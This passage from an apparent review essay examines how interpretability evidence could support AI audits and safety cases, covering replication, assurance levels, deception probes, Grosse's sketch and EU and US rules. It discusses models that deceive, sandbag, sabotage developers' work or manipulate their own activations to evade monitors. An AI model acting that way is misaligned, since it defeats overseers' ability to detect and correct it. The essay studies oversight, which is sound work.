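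Proficiency tests can also remain useful as methods change, because an organiser can give the same model with a planted behaviour to a team using a probe and a team using an activation verbaliser. The organiser would have to replace models as their planted behaviours became known. ISED thinks evaluators may have to withhold a large proportion of their test data, because developers can use the published part to generate similar training examples. It considers impartial third parties well suited to holding the withheld data.

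A standards body could set the number of independent cases now and revise the list of behaviours every year, because the arithmetic behind a pass mark doesn't go out of date. Choosing behaviours that resemble natural ones is harder, and a committee has no better ground truth for this than researchers do.

### A proposal for continuous public review

Open replication is the main alternative to waiting for a standards body. In June 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results that do not fit in a paper. Much of this is already in forum comments, social media threads and private messages, where newcomers may never find it. Researchers would also debate guidelines on the platform and could revise them whenever new evidence came in.

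The proposal would let readers trace each claim to the experiments, assumptions and other claims it depends on. If someone refuted one of these, the platform would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert anyone following those claims. For example, a release memo that relied on a deception probe would link to the probe's validation and to the model used in that validation, so anyone could notice if the developer had since changed the model.

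Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an imaginary study of a medical model that reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. The study uses activation patching to identify the components responsible. The auditors check the data, the code and the altered prompts, and reproduce the main results with new random seeds. They then find that the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When they compare the raw scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect.

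A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose "urgent", "non-urgent" and a third, irrelevant word each have a raw score of 2, so each has a probability of 33 per cent. Changing one component lowers the score of the irrelevant word to 0. The probability of "urgent" rises to

e² / (e² + e² + e⁰) = 47 per cent,

but the model still has no preference between "urgent" and "non-urgent". Rerunning the study would reproduce the misleading 47 per cent exactly. The auditors caught the error only because they knew to try another measure, which is the kind of knowledge a shared guideline could preserve.

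For claims about circuits, Lan and colleagues suggest four criteria. Two are the familiar requirements of faithfulness and minimality. The others are that changes inside the circuit should affect the behaviour while changes outside should not, and that the explanation should hold on different kinds of data. They also built a simple tool in which a language model reads a written account of a circuit and looks for evidence on ten points. Their sample account, of a circuit for the task with two names in a sentence, passes eight:

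- it claims to have found a small circuit;
- it gives evidence that the circuit is sufficient;
- it gives evidence that the parts are necessary;
- the circuit is in fact small;
- the result holds on new data;
- the examples are not cherry-picked;
- interventions support the causal claim;
- the method passes null tests.

The account fails on the last two points because it doesn't report results from several random seeds or explore ties during pruning. When two components look equally dispensable, removing one instead of the other may lead to a different circuit.

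The checklist would help a reviewer notice what is missing from a paper, but passing it is weak evidence that a circuit is correct. The tool reads the researchers' account without rerunning their experiments, so a confident description of a bad experiment could pass. Even honest evidence that a circuit is sufficient and necessary may not establish that it is correct. In Hadad and colleagues' toy network, researchers could find such evidence for two circuits that share no components. Lan and colleagues themselves warn against a false sense of rigour and want guidelines to be one consideration among many.

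They also answer the objection that the field is too young for standards. They argue that early guidelines will be imperfect, but that waiting would leave a larger and more disorganised literature to sort out later. General approaches such as activation patching and steering are also likely to outlast particular tools. This is a good argument for revisable guidelines, though it does little to support a fixed pass mark.

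Getting people to take part is the harder problem. Lan and colleagues have no users yet, and they acknowledge that checking other people's work takes time and brings little prestige. They hope public portfolios of reviews and replications would help researchers' careers. Another group, Second Look Research, already aims to produce open replications of interpretability and AI safety work. Volunteers may still prefer to replicate famous papers rather than the obscure probe that a release decision depends on, so someone would probably have to pay for the less interesting replications.

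### A replication of circuit tracing

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* illustrates what a replication involves. The interpretability company built its own version of a method Anthropic published in 2025 and applied it to GPT-2 Small. The central tool is a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It represents the input to the feed-forward part of each layer with a few active features, then uses them to predict the output of that part and of the corresponding parts in later layers. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph of how features influence one another and the model's answer.

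Goodfire chose a task that other researchers had partly explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should complete the second date with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons in GPT-2 Small that together suppress years before the first date and promote later ones.

Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens of text. It drew the graph for the sentence about 1711 and selected the 16 features with the most influence on each of the model's ten leading answers. It then ran the sentence with about 100 different starting years and calculated how strongly each feature promoted each possible ending. For a feature with activity a, the contribution to ending t is

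a (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) · uₜ,

where each d is the vector that the feature adds at one layer, and uₜ is the direction that raises the score of that ending.

The method found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the 2023 study. The feature that most influences the answer "18" is also active on later years in ordinary passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals. But its effect on the answer hardly depends on the starting year. It mainly promotes endings above 60, so it can promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790.

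Other features matched the earlier account less well. One affects the answer only when the starting year is 11, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison of numbers. Another, ranked 14th of 137 by influence, promotes small numbers, the reverse of what the task requires. A third promotes even numbers after odd ones and is also active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

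Goodfire concludes that transcoders can find interpretable structure in a language model, but that its results are less clean than those from 2023. It suggests two possible reasons. Goodfire selected features from a single sentence, while the earlier team combined results from many. Also, the formula for a feature's contribution was designed for ordinary neurons, which add only one vector each.

The result is encouraging for a method that generates leads. It is harder to judge as a validation, because the 2023 explanation is incomplete and some of the unexpected features may be real parts of the mechanism that the earlier team missed. Goodfire also picked out the clearest and most interesting features by hand, so we can't tell from its examples what share of the 137 were useful. It didn't set a level of disagreement that would count as failure, so readers could reasonably disagree about whether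 this was a successful replication or a partial failure. A reporting standard could have required that criterion in advance, and a compiled network would have provided a complete explanation to check the features against.

### What open models cannot show about closed ones

Goodfire tested Anthropic's published method with its own transcoder. The result cannot confirm any circuit that Anthropic has reported in Claude, because that would require Claude's activations and the transcoder Anthropic trained on them. A clear failure would also have been ambiguous, because Anthropic could have blamed Goodfire's activation function, which was simpler than the usual alternative, or some other difference in training.

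Model size also limits what a replication can show. GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and the null tests of Heap and colleagues showed that a result on small models may not hold on larger ones. Replicating on a bigger open model, such as Gemma 3 27B, reduces this problem, but it can't show whether the method detects something that may be peculiar to one closed model, such as how that model represents the suspicion that it is being tested.

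A proficiency test on open models could provide evidence about a developer's work on its closed model. An outside body would plant behaviours in the open models without revealing them, and the developer's team would investigate using the same procedure it uses on its own models. A poor score would give strong reason to doubt the team's findings about its closed model. A good score would show that the team can use the procedure competently, but the developer would still need to test the procedure on copies of the closed model with newly planted behaviours.

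## What do audit proposals and laws say about evidence from inside a model?

A developer has little reason to take a proficiency test unless an auditor, a customer or a law requires it. Several proposals and rules now cover outside evaluation of AI models. Most deal with who may look inside a model, but few address whether the methods for looking work or who should check them.

### The case for looking inside

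When outside auditors first examined the leading companies' models, they could do little more than send prompts and read the replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is not enough. A model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss jailbreaks and hidden triggers. They also can't study a model separately from the filters around it. And a developer that knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

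Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access an auditor can have to a model. Grey-box access gives the auditor limited internal information, such as some activations or the probabilities the model assigns to each word. White-box access includes the weights and permission to fine-tune. With "de facto white-box" access, the auditor can run any procedure on the model but can't copy it. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, training data, documents and the results of the developer's own tests.

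De facto white-box access would be enough for a fresh test of an interpretability method, because an auditor could plant behaviours in a copy of the model without the weights leaving the company.

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had and what methods they used, and that those who want more scrutiny should get more access. Neither conclusion depends on evidence that the auditor's tools work. They say interpretability tools give "stronger assurances" about what a model knows and can do, but that is true only of tools that someone has tested. The human team in the sandbagging game had white-box access and still misjudged most of the models.

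*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. It says this access lets auditors query a model repeatedly, use the same tests whatever the model's internal design, and get results that match how the system behaves in practice. The last advantage has weakened since 2024, because models now often recognise tests. Still, anyone with access can try a prompt that an auditor found makes a model misbehave, whereas to accept a finding that a "deception" feature is active, they first have to decide whether the sparse autoencoder behind it is reliable.

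In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose that audits, certification, insurance and procurement get their evidence from interpretability. Developers would build models from parts that people can inspect, and would keep permanent logs attributing decisions to particular circuits. An auditor could check that circuits for detecting bias activate across demographic groups, and an insurer could examine how robust the safety-critical circuits are.

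Sengupta and colleagues recognise the danger of "explanation theater", a compelling account that fails under scrutiny, and acknowledge that several explanations may fit the same behaviour. They propose that certifiers use standard interventions to confirm that a circuit behaves consistently from one model version to the next. This test would detect a change in the circuit but not a label that was wrong from the start, in which case the permanent log would record the same mistake for every decision.

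### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a full system of outside audits. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims, and would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Some contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but also have an interest in its growth.

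The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The higher the level, the less the auditor has to take the company's word for.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access to the model | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with written reasoning and raw output scores | Most of what the company says about itself |
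| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to the main systems | That the areas sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models | That the monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Weights, training data and deployment settings, with tamper-evident records | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks or an unknown attack on well-studied cryptography |

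An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor would reproduce a sample of the company's own evaluations and interview staff to learn whether it follows its written policies. At AAL-3, auditors would watch major training runs and release decisions as they happen. AAL-4 is meant to give "treaty-grade" confidence, enough for rival countries to rely on, and would involve unannounced inspections and hardware tests.

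Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

Interpretability first appears at AAL-2, where auditors would use their access to model internals to investigate sandbagging. By AAL-3, they would carry out "comprehensive interpretability research" on the company's models. The definitions of the levels specify how long the auditor should work and what it should see, but they include no detection rate, so an auditor with complete access and a probe that misses most deception could meet the requirements for AAL-3. The levels measure how much an auditor depends on the company, but an auditor can also depend too much on its own instruments. In the table's entry for AAL-3, the auditor assumes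 that the monitoring works, which is close to an acknowledgment of this problem.

Elsewhere, the proposal does address whether tests are valid. Under the proposal, auditors should check that an evaluation measures what it is meant to measure and reflects real conditions of use. They should test safeguards under strong attack, which would cover a probe used as an alarm. They should be free to choose their own measures of success, and should register their plans before they see results. Companies should agree not to look at the auditors' test material or train on it without permission. Applied to interpretability, these rules would make the auditor responsible for validation and let it plant behaviours of its choosing in a model, keep the answers secret and decide in advance what counts as a pass.

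At the sandbagging team's pace, the minimum test for a claim of absence would take about 5,700 hours. If an hour of an auditor's time cost $150, the test would cost $855,000, most of the budget for a $1 million AAL-2 audit. Auditors would do better to validate a method beforehand and spread the cost across audits, so that each audit needs only a short check on the new model.

AAL-2 audits are also supposed to catch companies that report only their best results. If a company had picked its probe from many versions, the auditor would need either new test models or records of the other versions.

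Companies will worry that auditors might leak what they see. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored laptops, work on company premises, and secure computing environments that hide the model from the auditor and the test from the company. Anthropic and AISI have tried such an environment, but only with small models not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. This rule would be effective for interpretability, where a company could otherwise cite a probe's result without letting anyone else run the probe.

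### Who would audit the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors, with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists might earn further endorsements in areas such as capability evaluation, alignment, control, cybersecurity or biosecurity, but interpretability is not among the examples given. An alignment specialist might know interpretability well, but a certificate that didn't test for it would not show that the holder can tell a working probe from a broken one.

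A second institution would oversee the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The new body would be a nonprofit that sets standards subject to government approval, inspects audits, fines auditors for serious violations and can withdraw their accreditation. To resist capture, it would have varied sources of funding and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries.

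The paper suggests measuring audit quality by whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This is useful when judgement is the main source of error, but less so when the evidence comes from the same tool, because two auditors who read the same outdated probe will agree and both be wrong. The paper also suggests having a second auditor repeat the audit with the same access, which has the same weakness unless that auditor uses different methods. An oversight body would learn more from a proficiency test in which auditors try to find behaviours deliberately planted in a model.

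The rules on independence are stricter at higher levels. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit, and audit firms should not depend heavily on one client. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay for the audit, so Anthropic's paid arrangement with Accenture would not qualify. Brundage and colleagues also consider a company's internal audit department too close to it to provide credible assurance on its own.

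### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people access the model. If one of these changed materially, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower status until someone reviewed it. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review releases and incidents when they occurred, and monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

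This rule would have stopped the imaginary developer from reusing its old deception probe on a new model. The old model would have been named in the validation, and the approval would have ended when the developer replaced that model.

Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Brundage and colleagues note that nobody agrees on what should trigger a new certification, and a developer that updates its model every week can't repeat a long audit each time. Duan's experiments suggest that any fine-tuning should count as material for probes, which could regain approval by passing a short test on known cases.

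### Declaring the assumptions

A finding can lapse only if someone has written down its assumptions, and *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes making that record a legal requirement. The proposal concerns tests of dangerous capabilities, in which evaluators give a model a simpler task in place of a dangerous one and infer that the model is safe if it fails. This inference assumes that the evaluators have thought of every important threat, that a model able to do the dangerous task could also do the simpler one, and that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. Predictions about future models need further assumptions, for instance that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop before the danger arises.

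Developers would justify the assumptions behind their evaluations and publish those assumptions unless publication was dangerous. Outside experts would review the justifications. If the experts found them inadequate, development would have to stop.

Barnett and Thiergart don't discuss how to validate interpretability methods, but the duty would fit a deception probe well. The developer in the running example would have to defend at least four assumptions:

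- The new model represents lying in the same direction as the model on which the developer trained the probe.
- The lies that matter resemble the lies in the training examples.
- The model has not learned to lie without activating that direction.
- The 10,000 conversations in the test resemble those the model will have after release.

A few days of testing could support or refute the first assumption. The second and third are much harder to defend for strategic deception, because researchers have no confirmed natural examples of it. Barnett and Thiergart see a similar divide in capability tests. They think developers may be able to justify their assumptions about human misuse, where evaluators can compare themselves with human attackers. They see no current way to justify assumptions about a model that acts on its own, since it may notice routes to harm that people overlook or deliberately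 underperform.

The proposal is therefore much stricter than a disclosure rule. If a developer's case for safety depended on a claim that its model has no hidden aims, reviewers who applied the standard strictly would probably have to halt development. Someone who finds that too drastic could keep the declaration and outside review but attach a milder penalty, such as barring the developer from citing the result in its case for release.

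### A safety case that depends on interpretability

In 2024 Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched a complete argument of this kind. He was considering models at "ASL-4", a level in Anthropic's safety policy for systems that might, for example, give serious help with biological weapons or do AI research autonomously. Such a model might sabotage the company's work or undermine its safety tests. Grosse outlined three possible safety cases, one of which uses sparse autoencoders or similar tools to show that the model isn't doing so. It has four main premises:

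- Researchers can find features for states such as deception, malign planning or the intent to carry out a harmful plan.
- The model can't commit serious sabotage without activating at least one of them.
- Monitors read these features while the model is in use, and any session that triggers them gets a detailed analysis.
- The model can't manipulate its own activations to avoid the monitors.

Features that a safe model should almost never activate would be of "high concern". If one activated more than a handful of times in use, the company would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one. Features of "medium concern", such as lying, would matter only in some contexts, since a model may have to lie when it plays a character.

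Grosse's sketch includes a plan for validating the method. Researchers would train models to misbehave, switch off a suspect feature and see whether the misbehaviour stopped. They would also steer a model's features to see whether it behaves differently when it represents its situation as real use rather than a test. A red team would try to build a misaligned model that could defect in a specific context without being caught, and a blue team would try to catch it with the same tools the company uses on its real models. This is close to the blind test that interpretability needs, but the developer would be testing its own method.

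Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find the features of high concern. The argument requires that these features almost never activate in ordinary use. But an autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training data, so it is least likely to learn the ones that matter most. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on planted features, the autoencoders recovered mostly common features, which supports this worry.

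Goldowsky-Dill considered several ways round the problem, each with a weakness. Researchers could train the autoencoder on a version of the model from before safety training, but the features may not carry over. They could feed the model transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write, but reading about such behaviour may not activate the same features as engaging in it. They could tell the model to misbehave, but a model fit for release should refuse instructions to do anything catastrophic. They could also use steering to make it misbehave, though it isn't clear how to apply features learned from a steered model to an unsteered one.

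Goldowsky-Dill thought features of medium concern would be easier. Researchers might find a "deception" feature by having a model tell harmless lies as a dishonest car salesman, and the same feature might activate when the model vouches for code in which it has hidden a flaw. He wanted researchers to test this transfer. Natarajan and colleagues' deception probe gave uneven results, which is discouraging. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to consider the transfer likely, but would struggle to become highly confident.

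Grosse had already listed finding such features as an open problem. One possible remedy is a rule that combines features and triggers the alarm when "intent to harm" is active and "this is a fictional character" is not.

Other readers questioned the premise that sabotage requires a known feature. If switching off a feature stops the sabotage in one test model, then that model needed the feature. But another model might use a different combination of features, as the two separate circuits in Hadad and colleagues' toy network suggest.

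One reader was more hopeful. He would be at least 80 per cent confident that a feature would catch a real attempt if it proved necessary in every case across a varied and realistic set of planted-behaviour models, and if researchers had found it without much tuning on those cases. An 80 per cent chance of catching an attempt would cut the risk fivefold. By the arithmetic used earlier for perfect scores, supporting that figure would take 14 independent models with none missed, and the models would have to resemble a real schemer. He also doubted that researchers would find such a feature, and worried about false alarms.

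The rule for withdrawing a model makes false alarms especially damaging. Suppose a "handful" means five, and the model handles a million sessions. A feature that misfired in more than about five sessions per million would probably force the company to withdraw a harmless model. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below that, the company would need about 600,000 independent harmless sessions with no misfires. A company could run such a test, but to pass it, the features would have to misfire far less often than current ones do.

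The last premise is easier to test today. One suggested test is to have a model write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible. If larger models did this better, the premise would be harder to defend.

Grosse did not present the sketch as Anthropic's policy. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* quotes his verdict that none of the three "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". When Anthropic wrote a real report on sabotage a year later, Bowman and his colleagues examined nine representative pathways to catastrophe. Bowman found that real deployments imposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. Still, the sketch is unusually clear about what a developer would have to prove before relying on interpretability in this way.

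### Guardrails for automated interpretability

Nobody can label millions of autoencoder features by hand, so researchers use language models to write the labels and check them. An error in the labelling model can then affect every label it writes. Its reports may also be skewed towards positive results or towards what the researchers seem to want. If developers use these results to improve the next model, then use that model for the next round of labelling, the errors can compound.

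Barez and colleagues propose five layers of protection. In the first, human experts review a random sample of the explanations, perhaps 5 per cent, without knowing which ones automated checks have already flagged. In the second, the system generates each explanation several times with different settings or models, and checks a fraction of them with causal tests such as activation patching. In the third, auditors build features designed to fool the system and check whether they succeed. The fourth layer tests the system on features whose meaning is already known, and requires it to report an estimated error rate with every finding.

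The fifth layer is for regulators, who should treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until it has passed human or causal checks. They should insist on reproducible results and a record of software versions. They should also recheck old findings when the developer improves the pipeline or fine-tunes the model, and should not base decisions on the pipeline's results in uses for which nobody has validated it.

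Random sampling estimates the overall error rate well but is a poor way to find a few dangerous mistakes. Suppose a pipeline has mislabelled ten features that matter for safety. A random 5 per cent sample has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing all ten. Barez and colleagues want the sample to cover different types of feature and levels of difficulty, and suggest elsewhere that people analyse the features with safety-relevant descriptions. Neither measure helps much if the pipeline has given a dangerous feature a harmless-sounding description.

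The fourth layer is the most direct requirement in any of these texts that an interpretability method be validated. However, some of the known answers may come from earlier human analysis, and people mislabel features too, so planted features would provide a firmer test. The framework also assigns much of the checking to "auditors" but doesn't require them to be independent of the developer, so a company could adopt the first four layers with its own staff.

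Barez and colleagues set similar conditions for a model's reports on its own internal states. A report should agree with the results of interventions and other methods and stay the same when someone rephrases the question. They do not accept even a consistent report as proof that the model has no hidden objective.

### The European Union's code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside evaluation of the most capable models. Developers can comply with the AI Act in other ways, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, so the code binds only those who sign it. The European Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models and recall them were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

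According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, the first draft of the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", although the AI Act did not provide for such outside audits. There was later talk of removing the requirement, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the final version kept it.

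In an appendix to its chapter on safety and security, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires developers to have independent external evaluators test their models. A developer is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The first exemption depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, and two models with the same scores may differ in ways the benchmarks don't measure. The second could matter a great deal for interpretability, because few people outside the developers have the necessary skills and nobody yet accredits them.

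Under the code, evaluation teams should have access to activations and gradients where appropriate, which leaves the developer some room to decide that black-box access is enough. The Commission has more power under the Act, which lets it request access to a model, including its source code, for its own evaluations. In 2021, Google lobbied against reliance on source code, asserting that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

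The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, which is the closest any current rule comes to requiring validated methods. Under two further principles, signatories should use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk, and should continuously assess whether their safeguards work. A probe that blocks dangerous answers is a safeguard, so its owner should keep testing it.

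"State of the art" is a weak standard in a young field. A developer could have met it by using the best tool in AuditBench, even though that tool often missed the planted behaviour. The code doesn't require interpretability methods to reach any particular detection rate. It also leaves the developer responsible for showing that its own evaluations are valid, although outside evaluators and the Commission may disagree with the result.

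### American laws and international pledges

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and the measures meant to reduce them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used none could comply by saying so. The law does not specify whether evaluators may see a model's activations or whether anyone must validate the methods behind an assessment.

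Another part of SB 53 might still cover a bad interpretability claim. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer could violate this rule by citing a probe that found no problem after learning that the probe had failed on the new model. A developer that had never tested the probe on that model could plead good faith, but it would also have to persuade a court that relying on an untested probe was reasonable. That will be harder once other developers routinely test their probes.

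New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, though replication alone would not expose a badly designed test. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, which does not require such records. Neither SB 53 nor the June version of the RAISE Act addresses access to activations or the validation of interpretability methods.

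Companies have also made voluntary promises. In the 2026 White House accord, signatories including Anthropic pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge doesn't specify what the auditors may see. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate". That wording lets a company decide that a given model or method needs no outside test. The Call has no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

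Brundage and colleagues suggest that public bodies require an audit at a stated assurance level before they buy AI for uses such as health or defence. A contract can be more specific than a statute and is easier to revise, so a defence ministry could require error rates for any interpretability method a supplier cites, years before a legislature agreed on the wording of a law.

The table compares what each text provides on outside evaluation, access to internals and validation of the method itself.

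| Text | Outside evaluation | Access to internals | Must someone validate the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Yes, with more access for closer scrutiny | White-box or de facto white-box | Not a condition; auditors disclose the methods they used |
| Sengupta and colleagues | Audits, certification and insurance | Built into the model's design | In part; certifiers test whether circuits behave consistently |
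| Brundage and colleagues | Yes, at four levels | Grey-box at AAL-2, white-box at AAL-3 | Yes, as part of a general duty on the auditor to use valid tests |
| Barnett and Thiergart | Expert review of the developer's assumptions | Not addressed | In effect; the developer justifies its assumptions and outsiders review them |
| Grosse's sketch | Not part of the argument | The whole case depends on it | Yes, by the developer, on planted-behaviour models |
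| Barez and colleagues' guardrails | Auditors, who need not be independent | Assumed | Yes, with error rates from known cases |
| EU code of practice | Required of signatories, with two exemptions | Where appropriate | Only as part of a general duty on the developer to use valid evaluations |
| SB 53 | Developers disclose how far they used it | Silent | Silent |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Records that let third parties replicate tests | Silent | Silent |
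| White House accord | A pledge to work with auditors or evaluators | Not settled by that pledge | Not settled by that pledge |
| Paris Call | "Where appropriate" | Not settled by that promise | Not settled by that promise |
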